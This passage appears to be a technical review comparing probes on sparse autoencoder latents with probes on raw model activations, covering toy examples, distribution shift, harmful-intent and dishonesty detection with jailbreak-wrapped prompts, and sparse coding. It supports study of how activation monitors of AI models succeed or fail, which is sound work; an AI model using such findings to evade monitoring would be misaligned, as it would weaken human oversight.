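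The two scores measure slightly different things. For the SAE, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso matched each latent to its closest true direction and counted every firing, however weak, as a positive answer. The 0.88 is therefore the score of single latents with no probe trained on them. A trained probe might do better by raising the cut-off or combining several latents. But at least 12,288 of the 16,384 directions have no latent of their own, and the SAE's average leaves them out, whereas a raw-activation probe can be trained for any of them.

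When latents do badly on a real model, the reason may be that the model doesn't store the concept as a direction. The experiment is most useful for ruling out this explanation, because every concept in it is a direction by construction and the SAEs still learned the concepts imperfectly. Raising L0 made the latents miss fewer examples of a concept but fire on more examples without it, and no setting came close to a perfect F1.

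### Reading every token

The main comparison used only each text's last token. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* also tested probes that used the whole text, on a random sample of 60 tasks. SAE probes on the last token beat the raw-activation baseline on 2.2% of tasks. That share rose to 19.6% when the SAE probes used each latent's maximum over all tokens and the baseline still used only the last token.

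That comparison gives the SAE probe more to read. To even it out, the study built a baseline with learned weights over tokens, usually called an attention probe. It learns two vectors, *q* and *v*, and scores a text with activations h₁, …, h_T as

score = Σₜ aₜ (v·hₜ), where aₜ = exp(q·hₜ) / Σₛ exp(q·hₛ)

The vector *q* determines which tokens count, and *v* determines what the probe reads from them.

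The two texts from the section on choosing tokens have the same raw maxima. Text A has a French token, (2, 0), and a question token, (−0.6, −0.8). Text B has the same French token and an empty one, (0, 0). If *v* is the question direction, (−0.6, −0.8), and *q* is 3*v*, the question token in text A gets 99.9% of the weight and the score is 1.00. In text B, the empty token gets 97% of the weight and the score is −0.03.

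When this baseline was included and both methods could use either the last token or the whole text, the SAE probes' share of wins dropped to 8.7%. The three percentages are consistent with 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46 tasks, so ties or exclusions may account for the other 14 of the 60 tasks. The win counts are small, and the misleading result differs from the fair one by only about five tasks.

The AUCs for individual tasks show where the wins came from. The SAE here has an L0 of 408:

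| Task | Raw, last token | SAE, last token | SAE, maximum | Raw, attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines: Trump | 0.987 | 0.964 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Headlines: Iran | 0.991 | 0.947 | 0.998 | 0.996 |
| Correct answers in everyday physics | 0.885 | 0.854 | 0.790 | 0.903 |
| Whether two sentences are paraphrases | 0.891 | 0.823 | 0.777 | 0.867 |

On the Trump headlines, the SAE probe no longer outperforms the baseline once the baseline can use every token. On the Iran headlines it still does, but only by 0.002. For physics and paraphrases, the SAE probes perform clearly worse than the baseline whether they use the last token or the whole text.

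### Studies that favour SAE probes

The best-known positive result is the bioweapons study by Bricken and colleagues, published in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's online research series. They trained probes on synthetic prompts and tested them on several held-out sets, and some of their SAE probes slightly beat the raw-activation ones. Both kinds read the middle layer of an 18-layer model. The SAE probes had an L1 penalty and the raw-activation probes an L2 penalty, which shrinks all weights without pushing them to exactly zero. They chose the strength of each penalty on a synthetic validation set.

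*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* gives two possible reasons it did not find the same advantage. For the whole-prompt comparison, Bricken and colleagues took the maximum of each raw entry, the pooling that fails in the toy example. They also studied only one concept, which could be one of the few that favour SAEs. Nobody outside Anthropic can check, because the data is not public.

A third possible reason is the extra biology text in the SAE's training data, which could have produced latents for biological details that a general SAE would miss. A raw-activation probe has no comparable way to benefit from unlabelled text. The 113-task study used only general-purpose SAEs. If SAE probes do have a real advantage, it seems promising to look for it with SAEs trained on text close to the concept.

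Gallifant and colleagues reported a larger advantage on safety-related data. Their binarised SAE probes read the whole text, while their raw-activation baseline read only the last token. The last-token baseline is an obvious possible cause of the disagreement between the two studies, but Lamsiyah and colleagues don't attribute all of it to the baseline because the studies differ in other ways. Nobody seems to have compared Gallifant and colleagues' full method with an attention probe on the same data, a test that would show how much of the advantage comes from the extra tokens.

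In *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) also recommend SAE probes over raw-activation probes when little computing power is available at the time of use. When more is available, they prefer to add a description of the monitoring task to the model's input and train a linear probe on the resulting activations, which needed fewer labelled examples. The best way to make a concept easier to learn may therefore be to change what the model computes, instead of converting its activations into SAE latents afterwards.

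In contrast, *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark by Wu, Arora and colleagues, found that SAEs were not competitive at detecting concepts. One of the best methods simply subtracts the average activation of the negative examples from that of the positive ones and uses the difference as the probe's direction. However, the benchmark took its concepts from automatic descriptions of latents and used the described latent as the detector, without fitting it to labels. A latent with a wrong description would get a low score even if it detected something else perfectly, so this finding is weaker evidence about SAE probes fitted to labelled examples.

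### One to ten positive examples

Safety monitoring often involves many examples of ordinary behaviour and very few of the behaviour of interest. The 113-task study doesn't quite cover this case, because it shrank both classes together or kept at least 5% of the examples in the smaller class. Tyagi and Heimersheim trained probes on one to ten positives and either an equal number of negatives or all the negatives they had (1,750 for spam and 340 for dishonesty).

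Using all the negatives raised the average AUC of the five best probes by 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on dishonesty. It also raised their recall at a 1% false-positive rate by 0.093 on spam and 0.034 on dishonesty. This recall is the share of positives a probe catches when its threshold lets through one negative in a hundred. With 50 to 150 positives, the gain in AUC was almost zero.

They also had a language model write more spam emails. Doubling the number of positives this way worked about as well as doubling the number of real ones. Adding ten or twenty times as many made the average result worse, probably because the probes learned the language model's style. But SAE probes kept improving even at these ratios, while raw-activation probes levelled off and probes that compare a text with the average positive and negative activation became much worse. This hints that latents tolerate poor synthetic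 data better, though a probe that keeps improving may still not outperform the others.

The experiments do not cleanly test the inductive bias, because the SAE probes could use up to 1,024 latents, which gives them almost as much freedom to overfit a handful of positives as a raw-activation probe has. Tyagi and Heimersheim also fixed the settings in advance in their main experiments, since setting aside positives for validation would have used up most of them. They draw conclusions about using the available negatives and do not recommend one kind of probe over the other. They do warn that attention probes, the strongest baseline in the previous comparison, had lower AUCs than other probes when negatives vastly outnumbered positives. A researcher with three positives should therefore include a plain linear probe as well as an attention probe.

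### Comparing the two probes on one concept

The probe that does better on average over 113 tasks may still do worse on a particular concept. In the spam specification, the two probes already use the same examples and layer. They should also be tuned over about the same number of settings.

The difference between the two test scores needs an error range, which a paired bootstrap can provide. It draws a new test set of the same size from the original messages, with repeats allowed, and calculates both AUCs on it. Doing this a thousand times gives a thousand differences, and the middle 95% of them form the range. Suppose the SAE probe scores 0.955 and the raw-activation probe 0.962, and the range for the difference (SAE minus raw) runs from −0.016 to +0.002. The raw-activation probe is probably a little better, but a tie is possible. Calculating both AUCs on the same messages matters because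 hard messages lower both scores, so their effect mostly cancels out of the difference.

The bootstrap measures only the uncertainty from the choice of test examples, so it doesn't replace repeating the comparison on several random splits, especially when there are few training examples.

A small loss in performance may be acceptable if the purpose is to interpret the latents, but there is little reason to accept one if the purpose is to catch spam.

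### Speech, neutrinos and video

Studies outside text show the same split between what all the latents retain and what one latent isolates. Koriagin, Aparin and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering a Text-to-Speech Language Model with Sparse Autoencoders*, probed CosyVoice3, a model that turns text into speech. They used 500 recordings of laughter and 500 of neutral speech, and trained one probe on the 896 raw numbers, one on all 16,384 latents and one on a single latent:

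| Layer | Raw activation | All latents | One latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.885 | 0.866 | 0.508 |
| 4 | 0.980 | 0.948 | 0.805 |
| 8 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.909 |
| 16 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.929 |
| 20 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.695 |

From layer 8 on, the SAE loses almost nothing that a linear probe needs to detect laughter. But two probes that both score 1.000 might differ on a harder test. The earlier layers are more informative for this comparison, and the raw-activation probe scores 0.02 to 0.03 higher there. The task may also be too easy, because the laughter and the neutral speech came from different collections and a probe could separate them by their recording conditions.

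The single latents do clearly worse, and the gap is very large at layer 20. Koriagin and colleagues chose each latent by its weight in the probe trained on all latents, so testing every latent individually might find a better one. They saw similar gaps for emotions and accents, where single latents averaged at most 0.93 and probes trained on raw activations scored close to 1.

The neutrino study allows a finer comparison because several of its targets are quantities rather than yes-or-no labels. It scores each probe by R², the share of the variation in the target that its predictions account for. For event duration, probes on the 256 raw activations and on all 1,024 latents both had an R² of 0.78 at the last layer. The best single latent had an R² of 0.36, and it took 32 latents to reach 90% of the 0.78. For how concentrated the light was, R² was 0.60 for the raw-activation probe, 0.51 for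 all latents together and 0.05 for the best single latent.

The SAE thus preserves the information about an event's duration but spreads it over dozens of latents, while a linear probe can't recover some of the information about the concentration of light from the latents. This SAE reconstructed 99.4% of the variation in the activations, so a low overall reconstruction error doesn't guarantee that an SAE has kept a particular concept. The SAE may also have either spread out or lost the information needed for the error-prediction task from the first section, on which no single latent passed the checks.

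In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Egocentric State-Change Features in Frozen V-JEPA Representations*, Tjitrahardja (2026) tested whether V-JEPA 2, a video model, represents that an object is changing state, such as when someone cuts a vegetable. On eight-second clips filmed from the camera wearer's point of view, the SAE probe outperformed the best raw-activation probe, with an AUC of 0.751 versus 0.702.

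The gap of 0.049 is large, but the two probes differed in more than their input. Tjitrahardja trained them with different software and training settings, on a single split of the data. The 2,000 validation clips came from only 60 videos, and clips from the same video resemble each other, so the uncertainty is larger than the number of clips suggests. The pooling also seems to favour the SAE. It takes the maximum over all patches of the picture within each short time step, which suits latents but can distort raw activations. When the raw activations were pooled over the entire clip, the mean gave an AUC of 0.623, against 0.600 for the maximum. An attention probe over the patches, trained with the same software and settings as the SAE probe, would be a much stronger baseline.

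## Testing the probe on inputs unlike its training examples

Most of the comparisons so far tested probes on new examples of the same kind as their training examples. In practice, people often apply probes to other kinds of input. For example, they might use a spam probe trained on emails to classify text messages or emails in another language. Such a difference between training and test examples is called a distribution shift. A probe that scores just as well when the source, wording or language changes is much better evidence that the model represents the concept than one that succeeds on a single dataset.

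### Why a few latents might transfer better

Smith and colleagues distinguish three kinds of pattern a probe can learn. Noise is specific to the training examples, so a probe that learns it scores worse on any new examples. A spurious correlation holds throughout a dataset but not outside it, like the question marks that appeared only in the harmless prompts. True signal predicts the concept everywhere. An ordinary test set exposes noise but not spurious correlations, because its examples come from the same dataset as the training examples and contain the same correlations.

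Sparse probes looked like a way to avoid spurious correlations. Suppose one direction in the activations tracks the concept, with an average value 2 higher on the positives than on the negatives. A hundred other directions carry accidental cues, and their averages differ by only 0.2. All the values vary independently around their averages, with a standard deviation of 1. A raw-activation probe that weights each direction by its difference gets as much separation from the hundred cues (100 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 4) as from the concept (2 × 2 = 4). A probe on one latent that follows the concept's direction ignores the cues. If the values are normally distributed, the AUCs are:

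| Test examples | Raw-activation probe | One latent |
|---|---|---|
| Same kind as in training | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| New kind, without the cues | 0.84 | 0.92 |

The single-latent probe does worse than the raw-activation probe on ordinary test inputs but better on shifted ones, assuming the latent tracks the concept equally well in both kinds of text. If the latent responds to something narrower than the concept, the single-latent probe has no other signal to use, while a raw-activation probe can combine many partial signals.

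### Building a shift test

A shift test needs a second set of examples that differs from the training set in a known way, such as its language or source. The labels must still be correct after the change. A spam email is still spam when translated into French, but a text that contains the word "bank" may no longer contain it. Like the training data, the new kind of text should include examples of both classes.

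The researcher still has to choose *k*, the penalty and the layer using ordinary validation examples, but a good score on these no longer reliably predicts a good score on the shifted set. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* therefore compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression on the raw activations, as it did with noisy labels.

AUC and accuracy can differ sharply after a shift in the inputs. Suppose a probe gives two positives scores of 5 and 4, two negatives scores of 2 and 1, and the cut-off is 3. If every score drops by 3 on text messages, the positives get 2 and 1 and the negatives −1 and −2. The ranking is still perfect, so the AUC is 1, but the probe now classifies everything as negative and its accuracy is 50%. The researcher could fix this by moving the cut-off, which takes only a few labelled text messages. A fall in AUC is more serious because moving the cut-off doesn't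 change the ranking.

If a probe fails on examples unlike its training data, training a new probe on some of those examples and testing it on the rest can help explain why. If the new probe does well, the concept is readable in the new kind of text and the original probe learned the wrong direction or latents. If the new probe also does badly, the model may not represent the concept in that kind of text.

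### Detecting harmful intent

Smith and colleagues chose their harmful-intent task because they thought SAEs might have an advantage on it. The label described what the user wanted, whether or not the model refused. After adding the jailbreaks and harmless wrappers described earlier, they had 4,046 training examples, 1,014 validation examples and 3,850 shifted examples.

The prompts in the shifted set came from different collections, including one of harmless but toxic-sounding requests that models often refuse by mistake. The jailbreaks and wrappers were also new. Where the team had jailbreaks of different strengths, it put the weaker ones in the training set to make the shift harder.

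The raw-activation probe had an AUC of 1.0 on the training and validation examples and just over 0.999 on the shifted ones. Probes on single latents did much worse and could not even fit the training set. With five or more latents, SAE probes closed most of the gap, and with about 20 they were nearly perfect on new examples of the same kind. But they did distinctly worse on the shifted set, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Ranking latents by difference of means and selecting them with an L1 penalty gave similar results.

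One possible cause was the SAEs' training data. Google had trained the public SAEs for this chat model on ordinary text formatted as user prompts, without any of the model's replies. Smith and colleagues fine-tuned them on real chats, which closed about half the gap to the raw-activation probe. Training new SAEs on chats from scratch worked about as well. Adding the probe's prompts to the fine-tuning data made no significant difference, and neither did resetting some of the latents so they could learn something new.

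The raw-activation probe scored 0.999, which left almost no room for SAE probes to transfer better, though the experiment could still show that they transfer worse. The team had also used latents to clean up the data, and the raw-activation probe would probably have transferred less well without that cleanup.

Smith and colleagues offer four explanations for the SAE probes' poor transfer and suspect that several apply:

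- Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few of the model's concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would not isolate it in a few latents.
- The SAE may have learned the right concepts imprecisely.
- The dictionary may lack some of the directions that the concept needs, so the probe has to approximate them with others.
- Accidental patterns may have latents that are just as good as those for the true signal, so nothing steers a sparse probe away from them.

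Better SAEs could fix imprecise latents and missing directions. A more basic problem would be if harmful intent had no short description in terms of the model's concepts, because it is the kind of concept people want to detect. A linear probe transfers well to prompts from other datasets, which would be surprising if harmful intent were a vague concept that depended on the labeler's values.

### The dispute over what the result means

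In the same research note, from March 2025, the team announced that it was deprioritising fundamental research on SAEs. Smith and colleagues wrote that the probing result alone would not have been enough for this decision. They also cited other groups' negative results on probing, steering and removing knowledge from models, and the small number of tasks on which SAEs had beaten good baselines. They speculated that the field had over-invested in SAEs, but expected them to remain useful for exploring puzzling behaviour. Anthropic was still using SAE latents to search training transcripts in 2026.

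In a discussion under the note, the researcher Sam Marks questioned whether the experiment tested SAEs. Marks thought it tested a more general idea, that classifiers transfer better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts. If that idea is false, a probe on a few SAE latents might not transfer better than a raw-activation probe, even if the SAE splits every activation perfectly into concepts that people understand.

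Neel Nanda, one of the note's authors, replied to Marks that a small gap would have been acceptable, but a large one suggests that the SAE has not found the right concepts. In his view, either harmful intent isn't a real concept for the model or the SAEs are poor. Marks is right that a perfect SAE would not guarantee good transfer, so the poor transfer doesn't by itself show that the SAE is bad. The failure of single latents on the training examples is better evidence for Nanda's view, because it involves no distribution shift. It shows that this SAE had no latent matching harmful intent as the datasets define it.

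Another commenter in the thread with Marks focused on that definition. Suppose the model has its own version of the concept, which the commenter calls "schmarmful intent", and it has a correlation of 0.98 with the dataset's labels. A latent that follows the model's version perfectly would still make errors on the dataset, while a raw-activation probe can fit the labels directly. But the latent would better predict what the model will do. The commenter suggests using the probes to predict the model's behaviour instead, such as whether it will refuse a request after reading part of it. Smith and colleagues' experiment can't settle this, because they labelled the data without regard to whether the model refused.

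### Eight shifts and the "living room" latent

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* tested transfer on eight of its tasks, with 300 shifted examples for each. Three tests changed the language of the texts. Three others, on tasks about historical figures, altered how the names were written or replaced the people with cartoon characters. The last two used existing collections of unusually hard examples, one for grammar and one for logical entailment (whether one text follows from another).

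The raw-activation probes transferred better overall. But the comparison used the SAE with an L0 of 114, and an SAE with a higher L0 might have narrowed the gap.

The clearest failure was on a task that involved detecting the phrase "living room" in a sentence. One latent, described as responding to mentions of living rooms, had an AUC of 0.99 on English sentences. Its AUC fell to 0.64 on French translations of those sentences.

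To find out why, they had GPT-4o translate the phrase into 15 languages and measured the latent on each translation. It fired most strongly on the English phrase and not at all on the French one. So the latent responds to something closer to the English words than to the idea of a living room. The English examples could not have revealed this, because every positive example contained the English words. A description such as "mentions of living rooms" would not have revealed it either, because it fits both a latent that responds to the words and one that responds to the idea.

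An AUC of 0.64 is still better than guessing. If the latent could only fire or stay at zero, the share of French positives it fired on would be 28 percentage points higher than the share of negatives. Perhaps it responds weakly to other words about homes and furniture. This is easy to mistake for partial understanding of the concept, so it's worth checking what the latent fires on in the shifted texts too.

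The study also tested whether spurious latents caused the poor transfer. For each of three tasks on which SAE probes had transferred badly, it took the eight latents with the largest difference of means. Claude 3.5 Sonnet described the latents, and OpenAI's o1 ranked them by relevance, with instructions to rank a latent lower if it looked spurious given the coming distribution shift. For the living-room task, o1 ranked the latent for living rooms first and one for scientific equipment last. The study then trained probes on the top-ranked latent, the top two, and so on up to all eight.

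| Task | Change in shifted AUC from eight latents to one |
|---|---|
| Contains "living room" | +0.024 |
| Logical entailment | +0.052 |
| Historical figure was a politician | −0.077 |

The preprint's main text reports that the third AUC increased by 0.077, but this must be a slip because the preprint concludes from the result that the politician task needs all eight latents, and its appendix counts the task as a failure of pruning.

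Pruning therefore helped on only two of the three tasks, and only slightly. On the living-room task, it recovered 0.024 of a drop of about 0.35. Most of the loss came from a latent that was relevant but too narrow, which pruning can't fix. The gains may also overstate how much pruning would help in practice, because o1 had information about the kind of shift to expect that someone deploying a probe usually lacks.

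Marks thinks that choosing latents by human judgement is a fairer test of interpretability than simply limiting their number. Marks and colleagues had used such a method, SHIFT, on a classifier trained on biographies in which gender was a misleading cue. They removed the classifier's dependence on latents that seemed to be about gender, without needing labelled examples of gender.

*SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* found that deleting gendered words from the biographies also produced an unbiased probe. In an SAE on the embedding layer, where the model has not yet combined any words, removing ten latents worked better than removing all 45 selected latents from later layers. Marks accepts that the task is easier than it had seemed, and is less confident that the method would work on a harder one. Deleting words wouldn't remove a shortcut that has no fixed wording,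 such as a difference in tone.

### Answerable and unanswerable questions

The living-room task is tied to particular words. Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, chose a more abstract concept: whether the model can answer a question from the information it has. They trained probes for the chat version of Gemma 2 on 2,000 examples from SQuAD, a collection of questions about short passages, some of which the passage doesn't answer. They then tested the probes on four other kinds of question:

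- similar questions about very short passages, from a dataset called IDK
- yes-or-no questions about a passage, from BoolQ
- small equations, some of which contain a variable with no given value
- questions about the age of a person, who is either a famous actor or has an invented name

The last set depends on what the model knows about the person, since the passage doesn't help.

At layer 31, the best single latents classified about 80% of new SQuAD questions correctly, compared with about 90% for the raw-activation probe. Their performance on the other datasets varied widely. Several latents and the raw-activation probe did well on the equations. A few latents matched the raw-activation probe on IDK, and some did reasonably well on the actors, where that probe did badly. The latents did poorly on BoolQ.

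Heindrich and colleagues trained ten raw-activation probes on different random samples of SQuAD. The probes pointed in very similar directions, but their accuracy on the other datasets varied widely. A single raw-activation probe is therefore not a reliable baseline for a shift test, which is another reason to repeat the training on several samples.

Choosing the right latent was a large part of the difficulty. When Heindrich and colleagues searched each dataset separately, they always found a latent with an accuracy above 80%. But at layer 20, the good latents for BoolQ, the equations and the actors were different from those found using SQuAD. The SAE seems to divide answerability among several narrower latents, and labels from one dataset can only identify the ones that matter for that dataset.

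Combining up to five latents, chosen using SQuAD, improved accuracy on SQuAD but did no better elsewhere than the best single latent. The extra latents were chosen because they helped with SQuAD questions, so there was no reason to expect them to help with other kinds.

The study's main experiments used the latents' values before the activation function, which is an easier test than whether a latent fires. They also measured accuracy with a cut-off learned on SQuAD, so some failures could be cases where the probe ranked the examples well but the cut-off was wrong. The AUC on each dataset would show how many.

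Training on BoolQ instead of SQuAD made many of the results considerably worse. BoolQ's unanswerable examples pair a question with the passage from a similar example, so they cover only one way for a question to be unanswerable. Rewording the instructions around the SQuAD questions hardly affected either kind of probe, so a researcher who tested only such rewordings would have concluded that both were robust.

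### Stored linearly but not readable linearly

Raw-activation probes also sometimes fail under distribution shift, and narrow latents can't explain those failures. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, give a reason that applies to both kinds of probe. A model stores a concept linearly if it adds a fixed direction to the activation, scaled by how strongly the concept is present. Under superposition, the directions for different concepts overlap, so a linear function may not be able to read the concept back out.

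They illustrate the difference with the bounds by Garg and colleagues from the first section. Take a million concepts, of which 100 are present at a time. Leaving out the unknown constant factors, the number of dimensions needed is

any decoding method: 100 × ln(1,000,000/100) ≈ 920

linear decoding: (100²/ln 100) × ln(1,000,000/100) ≈ 20,000

An activation in Gemma-2-9B has 3,584 entries, which is enough for non-linear recovery but far too few for linear recovery. The constants could change these figures a good deal. In Barin-Pacela and colleagues' experiments, non-linear recovery needed about twice as many dimensions as the formula gives, which would be about 1,840 in this example. The linear figure is for reading all one million concepts, so a probe may still work well for a particular one.

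A probe can classify its training examples perfectly even when the concept isn't linearly readable in general. Barin-Pacela and colleagues use an example with three concepts, at most two of which are present at once. The training data contains concept 1 with concept 2 and concept 2 with concept 3, while the test data contains the missing pair, concept 1 with concept 3.

The toy model from the first section shows what happens. Let concept 1 be dogs, with direction (−0.6, 0.8), concept 2 French, with direction (1, 0), and concept 3 a question, with direction (−0.6, −0.8). This time the strength of each concept can vary, and the label is whether the strength of "dogs" exceeds 0.5. In the training data, 1.25 times the second coordinate gives the strength of "dogs" exactly whenever dogs are present, and a negative number when a question is present instead. A linear probe that uses this score,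 with a cut-off of 0.5, makes no errors:

| Text | Strengths | Activation | Probe's score | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | French 1, dogs 0.9 | (0.46, 0.72) | 0.9 | yes |
| Training | French 1, dogs 0.3 | (0.82, 0.24) | 0.3 | no |
| Training | French 1, question 0.8 | (0.52, −0.64) | −0.8 | no |
| New pair | dogs 0.9, question 0.8 | (−1.02, 0.08) | 0.1 | yes |
| New pair | dogs 0.4, question 0.1 | (−0.30, 0.24) | 0.3 | no |

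On the new pair, the probe misses the text that is mainly about dogs and ranks it below the one that isn't. Subtracting the strength of the question did no harm in training because dogs and questions never occurred together there. No other linear probe would work for every combination either, because the boundary at a dog strength of 0.5 bends at the point (−0.3, 0.4). It is horizontal for French texts and slopes down to the left for questions.

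An SAE can learn the same shortcut. If its encoder computes the dog latent by multiplying the second coordinate by 1.25 and applying ReLU, the latent has the right value on every training text. But on the first text of the new pair, its value is 0.1 instead of 0.9. Neither the raw-activation probe nor the SAE probe has a training example that would correct this.

The activation still contains the information. If the three directions are known, the only way to build (−1.02, 0.08) from at most two of them with positive strengths is to add 0.9 of dogs and 0.8 of a question. Finding this combination requires a method that works out which concepts are present before measuring their strengths.

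### Computing a new code for each input

Sparse coding, a technique older than SAEs, does this by solving a separate problem for each activation *h*:

z* = the code *z* that minimises ½‖h − Dz‖² + λ Σ|zᵢ|

The FISTA algorithm keeps the dictionary D fixed, starts with a code of zeros and improves it, typically over 100 to 300 steps. An SAE's encoder instead produces its code in a single pass, using weights learned from the combinations in its training data. For the French text about dogs in the first section, sparse coding restricted to positive strengths would find a code close to the better one that the encoder missed.

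Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested this on artificial activations with 50 to 10,000 known concepts. The target concept occurred with only one half of the other concepts in training, and with only the other half in the shifted test. A classifier on the codes that the algorithm computed using the true dictionary was about 97% accurate on the new combinations, regardless of the number of concepts. The activations therefore contained enough information to solve the task despite the shift.

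Nobody knows a real model's true dictionary, so sparse coding has to learn one. With up to 500 concepts, it learned a good dictionary and was more accurate than the linear probe on new combinations (0.92 against 0.83). With thousands of concepts, it learned a poor dictionary and was less accurate than the linear probe. SAE codes had no consistent advantage over the raw activations at any size.

An SAE could fail because of its encoder or its dictionary. To find out which was responsible, Barin-Pacela and colleagues kept each SAE's dictionary and replaced its encoder with the step-by-step algorithm. This did not consistently improve accuracy on the new combinations, so they conclude that the dictionary is the main bottleneck. With 5,000 concepts, the cosine between the learned directions and the true ones was only about 0.2 to 0.35, where 1 is a perfect match. TopK SAEs learned much better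 directions than the other designs when there were only 100 concepts, but this advantage disappeared at 5,000. More training data improved the dictionary that sparse coding learned but did little for the SAEs.

This fits Smith and colleagues' suggestion that important directions are missing from the SAE's dictionary, but it doesn't fully explain their results, because their raw-activation probe had almost no trouble with the shifted prompts. New combinations of concepts can make a linear probe fail, but they don't always, and harmful intent seems to stay linearly readable in Gemma-2-9B. The artificial data also had random directions and a deliberately one-sided split, so we can't use it to estimate how often real concepts cause this failure.

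Barin-Pacela and colleagues also tried sparse coding on real activations from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. They used eight text datasets from SAEBench and a code with 16,384 entries:

| Input to the probe | Average test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Codes from sparse coding | 95.79% |
| Raw activations | 95.62% |
| Latents of a TopK SAE | 94.63% |

Sparse coding beat the SAE on all eight datasets and the raw activations on six. Its lead over the raw activations is less than two texts in a thousand, a small gain for so much extra computation. More importantly, the test texts are of the same kind as the training texts, so the result shows that sparse coding is workable at this size, but not that it works better on new combinations of concepts in a real model. Barin-Pacela and colleagues know of no public benchmark of ordinary text that holds out known combinations of concepts from training.

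A researcher can build a small test of this kind by hand for a single concept. For example, they could train a spam probe on English spam, genuine English emails and genuine French emails, holding out French spam. They would then measure how well the probe ranks French spam above genuine English emails. A probe that has learned to treat French as evidence against spam will rank French spam too low. Comparing French spam only with genuine French emails could hide this error, because the same penalty would apply to both. Training a second probe on all four groups would show how high a score is possible.

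## What to conclude when no latent detects the concept

If no latent in an SAE detects the concept, that is only weak evidence that the model doesn't represent it. In the speech study described earlier, a probe on the raw activations detected laughter perfectly at a layer where the selected latent did poorly. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all of London's boroughs, but Anthropic's widest SAE for that model, with 34 million latents, had latents for only about 60% of them.

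The model may lack the concept, the SAE may have failed to reconstruct it, or the concept may be split across several latents. A few more probes on the same examples can usually distinguish these cases.

### Six probes on the same examples

The probes differ only in what they take as input:

1. The raw activation *h*, with one linear probe and one non-linear probe.
2. The SAE's reconstruction ĥ.
3. The reconstruction error, h − ĥ.
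4. All the latents together.
5. The best *k* latents, for a few small values of *k*.
6. The best single latent, after trying every one.

Raw activations and SAE reconstructions need separately trained probes. A probe trained on raw activations may do badly on reconstructions merely because they are a little smaller or shifted. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that squared reconstruction error measures how far the reconstruction is from the original activation, not whether a given target is still predictable from it. An SAE can therefore lose the concept despite a small error, or keep it despite a large one.

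The toy model from the first section shows how the results can fit together. Here are the four kinds of text that contain no question:

| Text | Activation | Reconstruction | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| French, about dogs | (1.4, 0.8) | (1.4, 0) | (0, 0.8) |
| Not French, about dogs | (−0.6, 0.8) | (−0.6, 0.8) | (0, 0) |
| French, not about dogs | (2, 0) | (2, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Neither | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

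A linear probe for "about dogs" has an AUC of 1 on the activations. Its best AUC on the reconstructions is 0.75, because the French dog text is reconstructed as (1.4, 0), which lies between the two negatives. Its best AUC on the errors is also 0.75, because only the French dog text has a non-zero error. The SAE therefore reconstructs the concept in the other dog text but leaves it in the error for the French one.

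With enough examples, a probe on all the latents should do at least as well as a probe on the reconstruction, since the reconstruction is a linear function of the latents. If the probe on the latents does worse, it has probably overfitted.

The table lists the most informative patterns. Claim 1 is that some function of the activation recovers the concept, claim 2 is that a linear function does, and claim 3 is that one latent or a few latents isolate it.

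| Probes that succeed | Probes that fail | What this implies |
|---|---|---|
| All six inputs except the best single latent | Best single latent | Supports claims 1 and 2, and claim 3 for several latents but not for one. |
| Raw activation, reconstruction, all latents | Best few latents, best single latent | Supports claims 1 and 2. Counts against claim 3 for this SAE, which spreads the concept over many latents. |
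| Raw activation, error | Reconstruction, all latents | Supports claims 1 and 2. Claim 3 fails because the SAE left the concept out. |
| Non-linear probe on the raw activation | Linear probe on the raw activation, all latents | Supports claim 1 if the probe fails on random labels. Counts against claims 2 and 3. |
| Best few latents | Linear probe on the raw activation | Supports claims 1 and 3 but not claim 2. The SAE's non-linear step has made the concept easier to read. |
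| Best single latent of a ReLU SAE | Linear probe on the raw activation | Suggests a badly fitted raw-activation probe, because a linear probe could copy the latent's ranking above zero. |
| None | All | Supports none of the claims, but does not yet show that the concept is absent. |

The researcher should decide in advance what counts as failure, such as an AUC more than 0.02 below that of the raw-activation probe. Many real results will fall between two rows of the table. In the neutrino study, for example, the SAE lost some of the information about how concentrated the light was and spread the rest across latents.

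### What the SAE leaves out

Smith and colleagues measured the loss from reconstruction in their harmful-intent study. A probe on the reconstructions scored 0.0018 below the raw-activation probe on ordinary test prompts, but 0.048 below it on shifted prompts. If these are differences in AUC, like the team's other scores, the reconstruction probe misranked about one in twenty of the shifted pairs, compared with fewer than one in a thousand for the raw-activation probe. Testing only on ordinary prompts would have missed almost all of this loss. Fine-tuning the SAE on chats reduced the loss on shifted prompts only to 0.039.

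They conclude that the SAE discards relevant information. The reconstructions may instead contain the information, but the probe trained on them may have learned a direction that transfers less well. Retraining the probe on shifted examples, as in the previous section, would help distinguish these explanations.

A linear probe's score can also be split exactly into two parts:

w·h = w·ĥ + w·(h − ĥ)

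*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) examined a probe that Taufeeque and colleagues had published and found that 26% of its margin came from the SAE's reconstruction and 74% from the error. Removing 50 latents selected to reproduce the probe's score changed 32.7% of its predictions on reconstructions, but only 2.1% on raw activations. Explaining this probe in terms of latents would therefore miss most of what it responds to. This does not prove that the SAE lost the concept, because a new probe trained on the reconstructions might still detect it.

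Before interpreting any negative results, *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* checked how much the SAE's errors mattered to the model. Replacing the activation with the SAE's reconstruction changed the model's estimate of a neutrino's direction by 0.65° on average, compared with 56° when it was replaced with the average activation. This is good evidence that the SAE kept what the model needs for estimating direction, but weaker evidence that it kept other quantities, such as the concentration of light. The study also trained SAEs from four random starting points and drew conclusions about the model only from results that recurred across them. This rule is sensible for negative results too.

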